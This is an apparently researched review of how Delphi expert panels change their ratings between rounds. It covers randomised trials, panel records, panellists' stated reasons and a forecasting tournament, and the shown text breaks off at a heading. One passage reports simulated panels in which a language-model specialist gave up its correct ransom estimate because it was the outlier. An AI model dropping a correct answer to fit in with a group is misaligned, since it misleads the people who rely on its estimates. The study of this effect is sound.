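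Experts who did not see their old ratings changed their answers on a larger share of the items. They may also have moved further towards the group's response, though Meijering and Tobi are more cautious about this finding. Agreement among the experts did not rise more in one condition than in the other.

Counting changed answers isn't enough to establish the second result, because an expert can also change an answer by moving away from the group. Meijering and Tobi developed two conformity indices as part of the study. A simpler index of this kind, the Group Conformity Index, appears in the work of Birko, Dove and Özdemir, in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, who simulated Delphi panels on a computer. If the index is c, an expert's next rating is

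c × (mean of the nearest cluster of ratings) + (1 − c) × (the expert's current rating),

rounded to the nearest point on the scale. An expert with c = 0 never moves, and one with c = 1 adopts the cluster's mean outright. This is the weight of advice again, with the nearest group of like-minded colleagues as the adviser.

### More movement without more agreement

It seems odd that experts could move further towards the group without agreeing more, but there are several ways it can happen.

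Hiding experts' old ratings could considerably increase the number of items they change but hardly affect agreement, if most of the changes are small corrections by experts already near the mean. When agreement means a small variance, each expert's contribution to disagreement is the square of their distance from the mean. An expert who starts four points away and moves one point closer reduces that square from 16 to 9, a fall of 7. An expert who starts one point away and moves to the mean reduces it only from 1 to 0. It therefore takes about seven of these small corrections to increase agreement as much as one correction by the outlier.

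Another possibility is that the hidden ratings made experts' second answers less precise. Let σ be the standard deviation of the first ratings, w the share of the distance that everyone moves towards the mean, and τ the standard deviation of any random error that enters the second rating. The variance of the second ratings is then

(1 − w)²σ² + τ².

Suppose the standard deviation of the first ratings, σ, is 2 points. Experts who see their old ratings move 20% of the way towards the mean and add no random error, which reduces the standard deviation to 1.6. Experts who don't see them move 30% of the way, which would reduce it to 1.4. But if they also add random error of about 0.8 of a point, the standard deviation goes back up to 1.6. The second group then agrees no more closely than the first, even though it has moved 50% further towards the mean.

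Experts can also converge on different ratings. In a panel with one camp around 3 and another around 8, everyone might move to the average of their own camp. Many more pairs of experts would then give identical ratings, but the gap between the camps would be as wide as before. Whether an organiser reports a gain in agreement therefore depends on the measure. When Birko and colleagues varied conformity from none to complete in their simulations, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, changed by 0.50. The interquartile range changed by only 0.08 of its maximum, or about three quarters of a point on their ten-point scale.

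The rating scale also affects how much consensus a study finds. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* describes a comparison of three-, five- and nine-point scales. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus, and the five-point scale with a 75% cut-off produced the least. In *Probing the Power of Apollo*, the doctoral thesis that includes the urban sustainability trial, Meijering (2016) therefore asks organisers to justify their choice of agreement index.

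The trial may also have missed a real difference in agreement. It measured movement for each expert, but agreement can only be measured across a group, so each condition supplied just one figure per item. This makes a modest gain in agreement harder to detect than a modest increase in movement.

### Forgetting the old rating

The random error in the formula could be bad memory. The list in the final round had 27 components, and the three rounds ran from May to October 2015, so an expert who rated housing a 6 in the first round might well have rated it a 7 later without having changed their mind.

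Forgetting alone could produce all three of the trial's results. Suppose experts who can't see their old ratings have forgotten them and rate everything afresh, ignoring the group. Suppose also that their new ratings correlate with the old ones at a fairly consistent 0.8 and have the same standard deviation of 2 points. On a scale of whole numbers, roughly 70% of the ratings would change. A conformity index would count this drift, which can be measured with a repeat-only control, as movement towards the group. The spread of ratings would stay the same.

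Another trial inside a Delphi survey, *Impact of question order on prioritisation of outcomes*, found that people's ratings depended on the order of the questions. So experts don't carry a fixed score for each item in their heads, and someone who has to rate an item again will probably reconstruct the score from whatever the questionnaire brings to mind.

The anchoring explanation may still be right. An expert who re-rates housing without seeing their earlier 6 may consider the group's view more fairly, which is what the organisers would want. But the group's figure is then the only number on the form, and an expert who can't remember their first rating may anchor on it instead for that reason.

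Organisers would need four conditions rather than two to separate these explanations. They would show or hide the old rating, and also show or withhold the group's response. If hiding the old rating produced as many extra changes without the group's response as with it, forgetting would be the main cause. If the extra changes appeared only when experts saw the group's response, they must have been using it. But organisers would still have to ask experts what they remembered to learn whether they had weighed the group's view or used it to fill a gap in their memory.

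Panellists changed more ratings when the old ones were hidden, but until somebody runs such a trial, we can't be as sure that more of them changed their opinions.

### Ratings with no answer key

Even if the extra movement was real, nobody can say whether it was an improvement, because ratings of relevance can't be checked against the facts. In *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016) likewise say they could not assess accuracy, because there is no "correct" choice of outcomes for medical trials to measure.

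Random assignment can therefore show that a revised form caused experts to change their ratings or to agree, but not that it made their ratings more accurate. The laboratory results don't show this either, because the gain there depended on who changed their ratings, and nobody knows whether hiding old ratings mainly leads the less accurate experts to change theirs. Hiding them could even make the group's mean less accurate, if seeing the old rating would have reminded a well-informed expert that they had a good reason for it.

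Organisers could partly solve the problem by running the same trial on forecasts that come due within a year, or by adding a few checkable questions to the ratings. The forecasts would show directly whether hiding experts' earlier answers improves accuracy. The checkable questions would provide weaker evidence, because an expert who knows the facts about air pollution may still have odd views about how much weight it should get.

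### Numbers or reasons

*The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features* (Meijering and Tobi, 2016) reports an earlier trial inside a study that ranked research topics in landscape architecture. One group of experts received summary statistics and written rationales, while the other received only the rationales.

Experts changed their opinions to about the same degree in both conditions. In the second part of the questionnaire, however, agreement developed differently in the two groups, mainly because it fell among the experts who saw only reasons. Meijering and Tobi conclude that rationales may increase disagreement. This is plausible because a median gives everyone the same value to move towards, whereas a set of arguments can support either side, so two experts who read it can reasonably move in opposite directions.

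But more experts dropped out of the group that saw the statistics. If dissenters were the most likely to leave, that group would have appeared to agree more than it did. Random assignment can't keep the groups comparable once people leave them for different reasons.

The fall in agreement also doesn't show that written reasons made the ratings worse. In Rowe and Wright's laboratory work, panellists changed their answers less when they saw reasons, but the changes they made were better. The landscape architects may also have disagreed for better reasons than before, but this is a guess because there was no answer key. When asked in the third round, the experts wanted both kinds of feedback and tended to find the written reasons somewhat more useful.

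Brookes and colleagues knew of no trial that had compared statistics alone with statistics plus reasons, although Dalkey had tried the comparison on students. Most organisers of real panels already send out statistics, so whether adding reasons helps is the more practical question for them.

### Whose answers the panel sees

A panel often contains distinct groups, and the organisers have to decide whose answers to show. The earliest randomised trial on this that Brookes and colleagues found was by Campbell and others in 1999. Physicians and health care managers rated possible indicators of primary care quality and saw the ratings of either their own profession or the whole panel. Different sets of indicators counted as valid under the two kinds of feedback.

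*The COMET Handbook*, a guide to developing lists of outcomes for medical trials, warns that pooling everyone's answers hides any difference between groups and makes the result depend on how many people each group contributes. If patients rate an outcome 7 on average and professionals rate it 5, the pooled mean is 6.3 with two patients for every professional and 5.7 with two professionals for every patient.

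Brookes and colleagues tested the alternative of showing each group's answers separately. They ran three trials while developing core sets for colorectal cancer surgery, breast reconstruction and oesophageal cancer surgery. A core set is an agreed minimum list of outcomes to measure in every trial of a treatment, or of facts to tell every patient. Patients and health professionals rated each item from 1 to 9, and in the second round everyone saw their own earlier score. Half also saw only their own group's ratings, and the other half saw both groups' ratings side by side.

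MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues (2017), in *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, repeated the comparison for prostate cancer and added a third type of feedback, which pooled the ratings of patients and professionals. In all four studies, an item was kept if at least 70% of a group rated it 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% rated it 1 to 3. Agreement here means the share of items that patients and professionals would both keep or both drop.

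| Core set | People rating items in round 2 | Agreement when people saw only their own group | Agreement when people saw both groups separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer surgery | 164 | 65% | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | 259 | 82% | 94% |
| Oesophageal cancer surgery | 252 | 65% | 78% |
| Prostate cancer | 158 (in three versions) | 92% | 90% |

In the first three trials, people changed about half of their ratings whichever feedback they saw (professionals in the oesophageal study changed over three quarters). The average size of the changes also hardly differed between types of feedback. The trials therefore found differences in agreement but little difference in how much people changed their ratings, the reverse of what Meijering and Tobi found.

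The explanation is probably the direction in which panellists moved their ratings. Suppose two patients rate an item 9 and 5, for a mean of 7, and the professionals' mean is 5. If the patients see only their own group's mean and move 30% of the way towards it, they go to 8.4 and 5.6, and their mean stays at 7. If they see both groups' means and move 30% of the way towards the midpoint, 6, they go to 8.1 and 5.3, and their mean falls to 6.7. The patients move 0.6 of a point on average in both cases, but their mean gets closer to the professionals' only in the second.

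Something like this seems to have happened with one colorectal item, passing blood, which patients had rated 7 and professionals 5. Among patients who saw both groups' ratings, 55% then rated it essential, compared with 79% of those who saw only other patients' ratings. But patients had rated another item, the number of lymph nodes removed, lower than professionals had, and those who saw the professionals' ratings became less likely to call it essential than those who didn't. With 46 items and just over 40 patients in each arm, chance would produce a few gaps of this size, so neither example is strong evidence on its own. Across the three studies, scores differed detectably between the two kinds of feedback in 21 of 240 comparisons, compared with about 12 expected by chance alone.

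Some of the gains in agreement are also less certain than they look in the table. In the oesophageal study, people who saw only their own group's ratings received only the items that their group had kept after the first round. The 65% therefore refers to the 29 items that everybody saw, and the 78% to a longer list of 51. Half of the items on the longer list were dropped by both groups, which counts as agreement. Still, on the 29 common items, the average gap between patients' and professionals' scores was 0.23 of a point when the form showed both groups' ratings and 0.40 when it did not, so some of the effect was real, though small.

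The colorectal study has a different problem, which is that the people who saw both groups' ratings disagreed more to begin with. The standard deviation of their scores fell from 2.25 to 1.73, while that of the other participants fell from 2.07 to 1.73.

MacLennan and colleagues found no meaningful difference between their three versions. They suggest that agreement had little room to rise, because patients and professionals already agreed on 84 to 91% of the outcomes in the first round. After feedback, they agreed on 87 to 92%. This explanation is plausible, but initial agreement in the breast reconstruction study was also high, at 91% under a looser rule, and the two kinds of feedback still ended 12 percentage points apart, a difference of four items out of 34. The prostate trial was also small, with about 15 professionals in each arm, so it can't rule out an effect of the size that Brookes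 and colleagues found.

The trial's most useful evidence on why people change their scores may be a by-product, the reasons they gave in a box on the screen. Of the 146 people who changed at least one score, 110 gave a reason. About half said that they had had time to reflect, and a third mentioned other people's scores. People may not know or admit what influenced them. But if these answers are even roughly right, much of the change in a real panel would have occurred whatever feedback the organisers chose, which would help explain why different kinds of feedback so often produce the same amount of change.

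### Immediate feedback and a list of favourites

If time to reflect, or to forget, accounts for much of the change between rounds, panellists who see the group's answers straight away should change less. Quirke, Battin and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence on this in *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*. They randomly assigned 222 parents, health care providers and researchers to one of two surveys about treatments for newborns with neonatal encephalopathy, a disorder of brain function. One survey had the usual three rounds. In the other, a real-time Delphi, people rated an outcome, immediately saw graphs of how each group had rated it, and could change their answer then or later.

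In the real-time survey, 86% of ratings by people who joined after the first 17 participants stayed the same. In the trials by Brookes and colleagues, where people had a reminder of their old score but returned to it in a later round, only about half of ratings stayed the same. The comparison is loose because the panels and subjects were different. People may also be more attached to a number they typed a moment ago, which could explain the difference.

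Quirke and colleagues favour the real-time version, partly because 83% of its participants finished, compared with 54% in the three-round survey. That is a large practical advantage, but their claim that the real-time version also improved convergence is weaker. The standard deviation of all ratings fell by about 4% in the three-round survey and 3% in the real-time one. The real-time survey shows more convergence only if one looks just at the ratings its participants chose to change, which are bound to have moved further than ratings in general. The two surveys also classified 25 of the 92 outcomes differently, and without an answer key we cannot tell which survey was right.

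In the most recent of these trials, Chalmers, Coulman and colleagues (2026) tried to make feedback more forceful. In *Optimising the Delphi survey method during core set development*, they asked specialists in obesity surgery to rate 97 items for an international patient registry. In the second round, everyone saw their own score and the median scores for their profession, the other professions and the whole panel. About half also saw lists of the five items most often rated as critical in the first round.

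The lists made almost no difference. Support for the items on them rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points among people who saw the lists and 2.3 points among those who didn't. Most of these items already had the support of more than 80% of the panel, which left little room for a larger rise. The software assigned people to the two groups by odd or even record number. Only 123 of the 272 people from the first round came back, so the trial could have missed a small effect.

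It also gives a rough idea of how much two groups differ by chance. In the first round, before anyone had seen feedback, the two groups disagreed about whether 11 of the 97 items belonged on the list. Brookes and colleagues found that between 3 and 22% of items were kept under one kind of feedback but not the other, and some of those differences must also have been due to chance.

By the second round the two groups disagreed about only four items, but both had become more generous in their ratings. The number of items that passed the 70% threshold rose from 58 to 70 in one group and from 53 to 66 in the other, although the survey was meant to shorten the list. Chalmers and colleagues suspect that people tried so hard to agree with one another that they lost sight of the need to choose. A rating scale lets a panellist call every item critical, whereas ranking forces a choice. The final core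 data sets, settled after a consensus meeting, contained 12 items.

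## Records of working panels and the reasons experts give

Few organisers run a trial inside their own panel, but every Delphi study leaves a record of each expert's ratings in every round. Researchers can use these records to see how often experts keep a rating and whether those who change it move towards the majority. But without a comparison group, they can't tell how much of the change the feedback caused.

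### Mental-health experts and a yes-or-no question

Barrios, Guilera and colleagues (2020), in *Consensus in the Delphi method*, followed 628 mental-health experts worldwide through five three-round studies, one each for psychiatrists, psychologists, nurses, occupational therapists and social workers. In the first round, the experts described what matters when assessing or treating people with schizophrenia. The organisers matched their answers to between 160 and 184 standard categories, such as attention. In the second round, the experts said whether each category was relevant. In the third, they saw their own answer beside the percentage of the panel who had said "relevant", and answered again.

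The experts gave the same answer 88.8% of the time. Half of them changed fewer than 8% of their answers, although at least one changed 82%.

These figures make the experts look more stubborn than they were, because most of them already agreed with the majority. On categories that at least 75% of the panel had called relevant, about 93% of the unchanged answers came from people who shared that view. A more useful measure is how often experts changed an answer when they were in the minority, which can be estimated from the averages that Barrios and colleagues published.

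| Share of the panel that said "relevant" in round 2 | Expert's own answer in round 2 | Share of answers in this band | Share of these that changed in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | Relevant | 88% | 4% |
| 75% or more | Not relevant | 12% | 46% |
| Less than 75% | Relevant | 54% | 26% |
| Less than 75% | Not relevant | 46% | 13% |

The last two rows depend on how "group opinion" is interpreted. Barrios and colleagues report changes towards and away from it, but for categories that fell short of 75%, only 46% of answers initially matched it. A simple majority can't include fewer than half of the answers, so for these categories "group opinion" probably means the verdict they received, "not relevant".

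Nearly half of the dissenters from a large majority switched sides, while almost everyone in the majority stayed. Some of this switching was probably random. Out of every 100 answers on these categories, 5.5 moved to the majority's view and 3.7 moved away from it. Random changes that left the panel's overall view the same would have moved equal numbers each way, so they could account for 3.7 of the moves to the majority, or almost a third of the dissenters. Only the difference, 1.8 answers in 100, is evidence that something pushed the panel as a whole. The experts were not also asked to repeat their ratings without feedback, so we can't tell how inconsistent they would have been without it.

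### Following the majority or shortening the list

When fewer than 75% of the experts on a panel called a category relevant, that share usually fell after feedback. Barrios and colleagues conclude that feedback builds consensus when at least 75% of a panel agrees and weakens it otherwise. They recommend 75% as the threshold for declaring consensus.

But they measure consensus by the share of experts who said "relevant", which is misleading when that share is below half. If the share falls from 40% to 30%, the majority against the category grows from 60% to 70%, so the panel agrees more than before. The drops were larger the further a category was below 75%. On the least popular categories, then, the experts were moving towards the majority, just as they did on the most popular ones.

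Categories with between 50% and 75% support are harder to explain, because the panels tended to move against their own majority, which is the opposite of what we would expect from conformity. Barrios and colleagues suggest that this was due to the instructions, which asked for a list that was as short as possible while still covering patients' needs. An expert with that in mind could see 60% support as a reason to drop a category. Some may also have known that 75% is a common threshold for consensus and treated it as a pass mark. If either explanation is right, a panel with different instructions might start to follow its majority at 60% or 90% support instead, and the case for a general threshold of 75% is weak.

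The researchers also report that age, sex, profession, experience and region had no significant effect on who changed their answers. Profession may be an exception, because in their table social workers were noticeably more likely than psychiatrists to keep an answer that went against the "group opinion" on categories below 75%. But there were only 36 social workers, and they had their own panel and list of categories, so the difference may not be due to their profession. The researchers dropped self-rated expertise from the analysis because it overlapped with other variables, so their data can't show whether the holdouts knew more than the swingers, which was Dalkey's explanation for the gains at RAND.

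### Clinicians who moved 0.3 of a point

*An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007) used a scale from 1 to 9, which can show small changes of opinion that a yes-or-no answer hides. The 346 participants, family doctors and mental-health professionals in England, rated treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic back pain in 64 clinical scenarios. Sixteen groups met for a discussion between rounds, and four larger groups took part entirely by post. Everyone saw their own first ratings and the distribution of the group's ratings before rating the scenarios again.

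For each point that a clinician's first rating was above the group's median, their second rating was about 0.3 of a point lower than it would otherwise have been. Clinicians below the median moved up by a similar amount. This is very close to the typical weight of advice in laboratory experiments, even though the clinicians were rating treatments in their own field.

The similarity may be partly a coincidence. Drift without feedback would produce the same figure if the clinicians' two sets of ratings correlated at 0.7, so the pattern doesn't establish that the spread of ratings shrank, as Carpenter and colleagues suggest. The reminder of their first ratings probably kept the drift smaller than that. Without a control group, 0.3 is best treated as an upper limit on how strongly the feedback pulled the clinicians towards the median.

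The clinicians' ratings also changed in ways that had little to do with convergence. On average, groups that met became slightly more favourable to treatment than groups that worked by post, by 0.15 of a point. Groups given a review of the research became 0.16 of a point more favourable than those without one.

### Why people say they changed a score

Some organisers ask panellists why they changed a rating, because the ratings alone don't show the reason. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020), in *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, analysed the answers from three surveys used to choose outcomes for trials of treatments for anal, stomach and prostate cancer. The prostate survey is the one in which MacLennan's team compared three kinds of feedback. Patients and health professionals rated each outcome from 1 to 9, saw the results alongside their own scores,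 and rated the outcomes again.

In the three surveys, 97%, 84% and 92% of participants changed at least one score. These are percentages of people, whereas the much lower figures for the mental-health experts are percentages of ratings. In the stomach cancer survey, which had 56 outcomes, someone with a 5% chance of changing each score, independently of the others, would have a 94% chance of changing at least one.

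A closer comparison is with scores that crossed one of the two boundaries on the scale, between "not important" and "important" or between "important" and "critically important". Among people who crossed a boundary at all, the median number of crossings was 8 out of 56 outcomes for stomach cancer and 9 out of 79 for prostate cancer. That is 14% and 11% of the outcomes, not far from the 11% of yes-or-no answers that the mental-health experts changed. (The text of the paper puts the share of people who crossed a boundary in the stomach cancer survey at 29%, but its table shows 75%. The 29% is the share who gave a reason.)

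In the anal and stomach cancer surveys, panellists were asked to enter a reason in a box each time a score crossed a boundary. In the prostate survey, panellists who had changed any score could explain why once, at the end. Fish and colleagues collected 2,298 reasons but could not classify 230 of them, which they left out of their published percentages.

| Reason for the change | Number | Share of the 2,068 classified reasons | Share of all 2,298 |
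|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reflect | 482 | 23% | 21% |
| Thinking from another person's position | 424 | 21% | 18% |
| The outcome's impact on patients | 394 | 19% | 17% |
| The outcome's importance | 311 | 15% | 14% |
| How specific or useful the outcome is | 211 | 10% | 9% |
| Personal experience | 156 | 8% | 7% |
| Other reasons | 90 | 4% | 4% |
| Could not be classified | 230 | – | 10% |

The choice of base hardly matters here, but it is important that the percentages are shares of reasons rather than of people. Only 357 of the 967 participants gave any reason, and they averaged more than six each, so a few people who gave many reasons could have shaped the totals.

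Nearly half of the classified reasons concern the outcome's impact, importance or usefulness. For instance, an expert who raises a rating from 6 to 8 might write that the outcome affects daily life. That doesn't explain the change, because the outcome affected daily life just as much in the first round. Something must have made the expert notice or reconsider this effect, which could have been other people's scores, a second reading or a conversation at work.

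"Time to reflect", which requires no feedback, accounted for 16% of classified reasons in the anal cancer survey (four weeks between rounds), 25% in the stomach cancer survey (eight weeks) and 38% in the prostate survey (19 weeks). Reflection may well play a larger part when people wait longer, but three surveys are too few to show this, and the prostate survey also asked for reasons differently.

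### Learning from patients or going along with them

Fish and colleagues call the second most common reason "vicarious thinking", meaning trying to understand how important an outcome is to someone else. In 291 of the 424 cases, people mentioned other participants' scores. The rest mostly mentioned meeting or listening to patients, or didn't say what had prompted them.

Treating all 291 as attempts to see things from another position probably overcounts them. Suppose a surgeon raises the score for tiredness after treatment because patients rated it highly. Patients know more than surgeons about living with tiredness, so their scores are good evidence and the surgeon has probably learned something. Another surgeon might raise the same score just because it was lower than most people's, which would be conformity. Both could write that other people's scores had influenced them.

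In about half of the 291 cases, people didn't say whose scores they meant. Another 103 (35%) referred to patients' scores. (The paper's figure of 24% is a share of the whole category.) Only 16 referred to health professionals' scores alone. Professionals gave reasons of this kind about three times as often as patients did (26% compared with 9%). If the professionals had mainly wanted to fit in with their colleagues, one might expect them to mention colleagues' scores more often, although few people would admit to conforming when the organisers were going to read their answers.

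The results also varied a lot between surveys. In the anal cancer survey, 64% of surgeons' reasons involved thinking from another position, compared with 15% in the stomach cancer survey. Fish and colleagues suspect that translation may have contributed to the difference, since the stomach cancer survey ran in eight languages. How the researchers classified short comments could also have affected the figures, even though several of them checked the categories.

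### Experts who keep their scores

All these reasons come from experts who changed a score, so we learn little from them about experts who didn't. Suppose 100 experts study the group's scores closely and 20 of them change a rating, while another 100 barely look and 5 of them change one. Of the 25 who changed, 20 (80%) can truthfully say that the group's scores influenced them. Yet 80 of the 100 who studied the scores were not persuaded to change. If the box for reasons appears only after a change, it collects nothing from those 80 or from the 95 who barely looked and kept their rating.

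The 80 and the 95 need different remedies. Experts who have studied the scores and rejected them might respond to better arguments, or might be right to keep their ratings. Those who barely looked at the scores would first have to read the feedback. Neither Barrios's team nor Fish's asked experts why they had kept a rating.

The closest evidence that Fish and colleagues mention is a questionnaire that Turnbull and colleagues gave panellists after a Delphi study had ended. Of those who replied, 83% said they had considered other people's scores when rating again. This makes it less likely that most panellists ignore the feedback. But it is easy to say yes to such a question, and someone who had only glanced at a chart of the scores could do so honestly.

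Written comments can help if organisers invite them from everyone. In a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025, organisers asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from artificial intelligence, and 214 completed all three rounds. The experts rated how severe each risk was likely to be, who was vulnerable to it and who was responsible for addressing it. Before the second and third rounds, they saw other experts' written comments, with summaries, and histograms of the panel's ratings.

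Some of these experts had clearly read the opposing arguments and rejected them. One thought that users should bear more responsibility for discrimination by AI systems than the developers of general-purpose models. This expert compared AI to a knife and argued that if manufacturers were held responsible for knife crime, they would make only blunt knives. Other panellists had argued that bias comes from developers' choices about data and training. The expert replied that nobody can trace a particular case of discrimination to a particular choice.

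That is reasoned disagreement, even if the argument is weak. But the organisers published only a selection of comments, chosen partly for clarity, and did not show how each writer's ratings had changed. The comments show that some experts considered the feedback and remained unconvinced, but not how many.

### Answers filled in advance

In the second and third rounds, the organisers pre-filled the AI-risk questionnaire with each expert's earlier answers to save the experts work. Each risk required two estimates of severity and 28 ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, so an expert who rated eight risks had about 240 answers to review.

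Filling in experts' earlier answers in advance makes keeping them the default, because an expert can keep a rating without reading the question. The mental-health experts also saw their earlier answers, but they had to choose "relevant" or "not relevant" again. The randomised trial that hid earlier ratings suggests that even reminding experts of those ratings reduces change. A completed form probably reduces it further, although nobody has tested this directly.

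The main article on the AI-risk study does not report how many ratings changed between rounds. A count alone would be hard to interpret, because it wouldn't show which ratings experts had reconsidered and which they had never looked at again.

The organisers think the remaining disagreement about vulnerability is mostly factual, so better evidence could in principle resolve it. They think disagreement about responsibility is mostly about values. For example, whether a company that supplies computing power should answer for harm caused by someone else's AI system depends on how much blame one assigns to indirect causes. On severity, experts differed most over the probability of catastrophic outcomes, especially for risks with no historical record.

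This is similar to Turoff's distinction between panellists who lack information and panellists with different interests. If the organisers are right, another round of histograms would have done little to settle the disputes about responsibility, and an expert who kept a rating in those disputes was not necessarily anchored on it. For disagreements that the Delphi study couldn't settle, the organisers suggest adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

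### Experts who answer a different question

The experts interpreted the question differently for one of the 24 risks, the welfare and rights of AI systems. Some rated responsibility for harm to AI systems, and others rated responsibility for harm to people. Feedback can't usefully bring such ratings together, because experts who agree about the facts could still choose different numbers.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, had a similar problem in a two-hour online workshop. They asked cybersecurity experts how likely criminals were to create working malware with an AI model's help, given the hardest of five test tasks the model could solve. The experts took 25% as the probability without AI. For each task, they had seven and a half minutes to read the material and write an estimate with a short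 reason, five minutes to discuss the estimates, and two and a half minutes to revise their own.

Seven experts answered every question in a workshop that followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a version of Delphi in which discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, among other things. Five minutes per task was evidently not enough. The researchers excluded two experts' answers because conversations after the workshop confirmed that they had misunderstood the question. Researchers cannot tell from the record alone whether someone who keeps an unusual estimate is anchored on their first answer or answering a different question.

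The experts in this workshop worked in two separate groups with the same materials. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, calculated that the two groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. (This is Tobias Lorenz, not the Lorenz of the Zurich experiment.) With so few people in each group, chance could explain the gap. Still, an organiser who had run only one group might have taken agreement within it as a sign that experts in general agreed.

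### Influences that people don't write down

A larger cybersecurity study used the same protocol. Under the procedure in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, experts first estimate alone, then discuss those estimates together and estimate again, and only the second estimates count towards the result. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a model of ransomware attacks with ten quantities, each of which the experts had to estimate for five levels of AI capability. Each expert therefore had to give 50 best guesses per round, along with a plausible range and a written rationale.

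Because all the experts were supposed to give a rationale in both rounds, these records include those who kept their estimates as well as those who changed them. Lorenz and Fritz compared the nine experts' estimates with their written rationales. Their measure of the spread of the estimates fell by about a quarter between rounds, from 0.73 to 0.55, but only about five of the nearly 800 rationales (0.6%) mentioned the panel's average or the feedback. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the experts moved towards the average without writing it down.

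The conclusion is plausible, but the figures understate how often the experts mentioned the feedback. The 0.6% covers both rounds, and the experts had no feedback to mention in the first, so the share in the second was probably just over 1%. The experts had also talked to one another, and someone who lowered an estimate because of an argument about law enforcement would naturally write about law enforcement, not the average. The language model that classified the rationales also had little text to classify. The experts left 13% of the boxes empty, and the rationales they did write averaged 234 characters, or about two sentences.

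Lorenz and Fritz also ran the study with the language models GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, each simulating five specialists. The researchers could read the text the models generated while working towards each answer, so these simulations left a fuller record, although they aren't evidence of how people behave.

One question asked for the average ransom that victims pay. The information sheet gave the average payment as $550,000 and the share of victims who pay as 30%. The question was meant to cover only victims who pay, so $550,000 was the right starting point, and the human experts used it. In each simulated panel, four of the five specialists multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000.

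The fifth specialist in the Claude panel understood the question correctly and answered $575,000. The summary for the second round gave a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert's estimate was much higher than the rest. The specialist then lowered its estimate to $275,000, and in the text it generated beforehand, it gave being an outlier as the reason. The panel converged but lost its only correct answer. In the GPT panel, the specialist with the correct reading kept its estimate and wrote that the others were probably including victims who pay nothing.

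## Forecasters who argued for months and barely converged

Delphi panellists can read each other's reasons but can't question the people who wrote them. If this keeps experts at their first ratings, they should move further when they can argue at length and earn money for being persuasive. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gave 169 people that chance in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other causes, some as far ahead as 2100. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), the institute's report on the tournament, describes "minimal convergence of beliefs".

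### Four stages, with prizes for persuasion

About half of the participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The others were experts on particular threats or on long-term risks in general. In a summary of the AI forecasts, Rose Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these figures are probably swapped, because her table includes forecasts from 88 superforecasters.

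Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interviewed the institute's research director, who described four stages:

1. Everyone made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The institute put superforecasters and experts on the same teams, and they could revise again.
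4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to revise.

Participants explained their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than five million words in total. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. The institute also set money aside to reward accurate short-term forecasts in 2024 and 2030.

A bonus that depended on what happens by 2100 would come too late to motivate participants, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-term questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, earning more the closer those predictions were. In a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people who tried to match superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for matching the truth, and both groups did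 better than people with no reward. But that experiment used short-term questions, and the method may not work as well for events decades away. It also doesn't reward anyone for changing their own forecast.

As in a Delphi study, participants in the tournament first answered privately, gave written reasons and revised their answers repeatedly. The main difference was that they wrote to each other directly, in teams, over several months, whereas Delphi organisers decide what panellists see. Only the last stage, when teams looked at one another's forecasts, was much like Delphi feedback.

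### Only the experts moved towards the other side

The superforecasters' median for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%. (The question counted any drop in the population to below 5,000 as extinction.) The gap between the groups shrank by about half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. The ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' shrank less, from 12 to about 8.

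The superforecasters didn't contribute to this convergence, since their median fell, moving further from the experts'. If both groups had given each other's opinions some weight, the superforecasters' median should have risen. Something else may have lowered both medians, such as reassuring news or further thought. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts might have become less worried because people were paying more attention to AI safety.

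Many more experts than superforecasters also dropped out. Karger doubts that those who left would have changed their forecasts much, but he accepts that dropout is a big problem for measuring change. If the worried experts were more likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Only about 30 AI experts gave final forecasts on this question. The gap narrowed by a statistically significant amount, but the test assumed independent forecasts, and these people had spent months talking to each other.

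Some of the arguments gave the other side little reason to change their forecast. Karger recalls exchanges in which an expert cited the risk estimate in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion, and neither persuaded the other. On other questions, people revised their forecasts after someone pointed out a fact they had forgotten. This fits Dalkey's suspicion that new facts might have more effect than opinions.

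The organisers had expected the two groups to converge. Avital Morris, who worked on the project, writes that they wanted to make sure the format wasn't to blame. She proposes requiring each side to show that it understands an argument before rebutting it, and having both sides agree in advance which short-term events would change their minds. Karger would ask fewer questions and guide the debate more closely. He points out that participants had only an online platform, with no required calls and nobody to look into why two people still disagreed.

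Neither proposes anonymity as a remedy. It might help participants who don't want to abandon their team's position in front of their teammates. But anonymous Delphi panellists also keep most of their ratings, so anonymity alone would probably not have been enough.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

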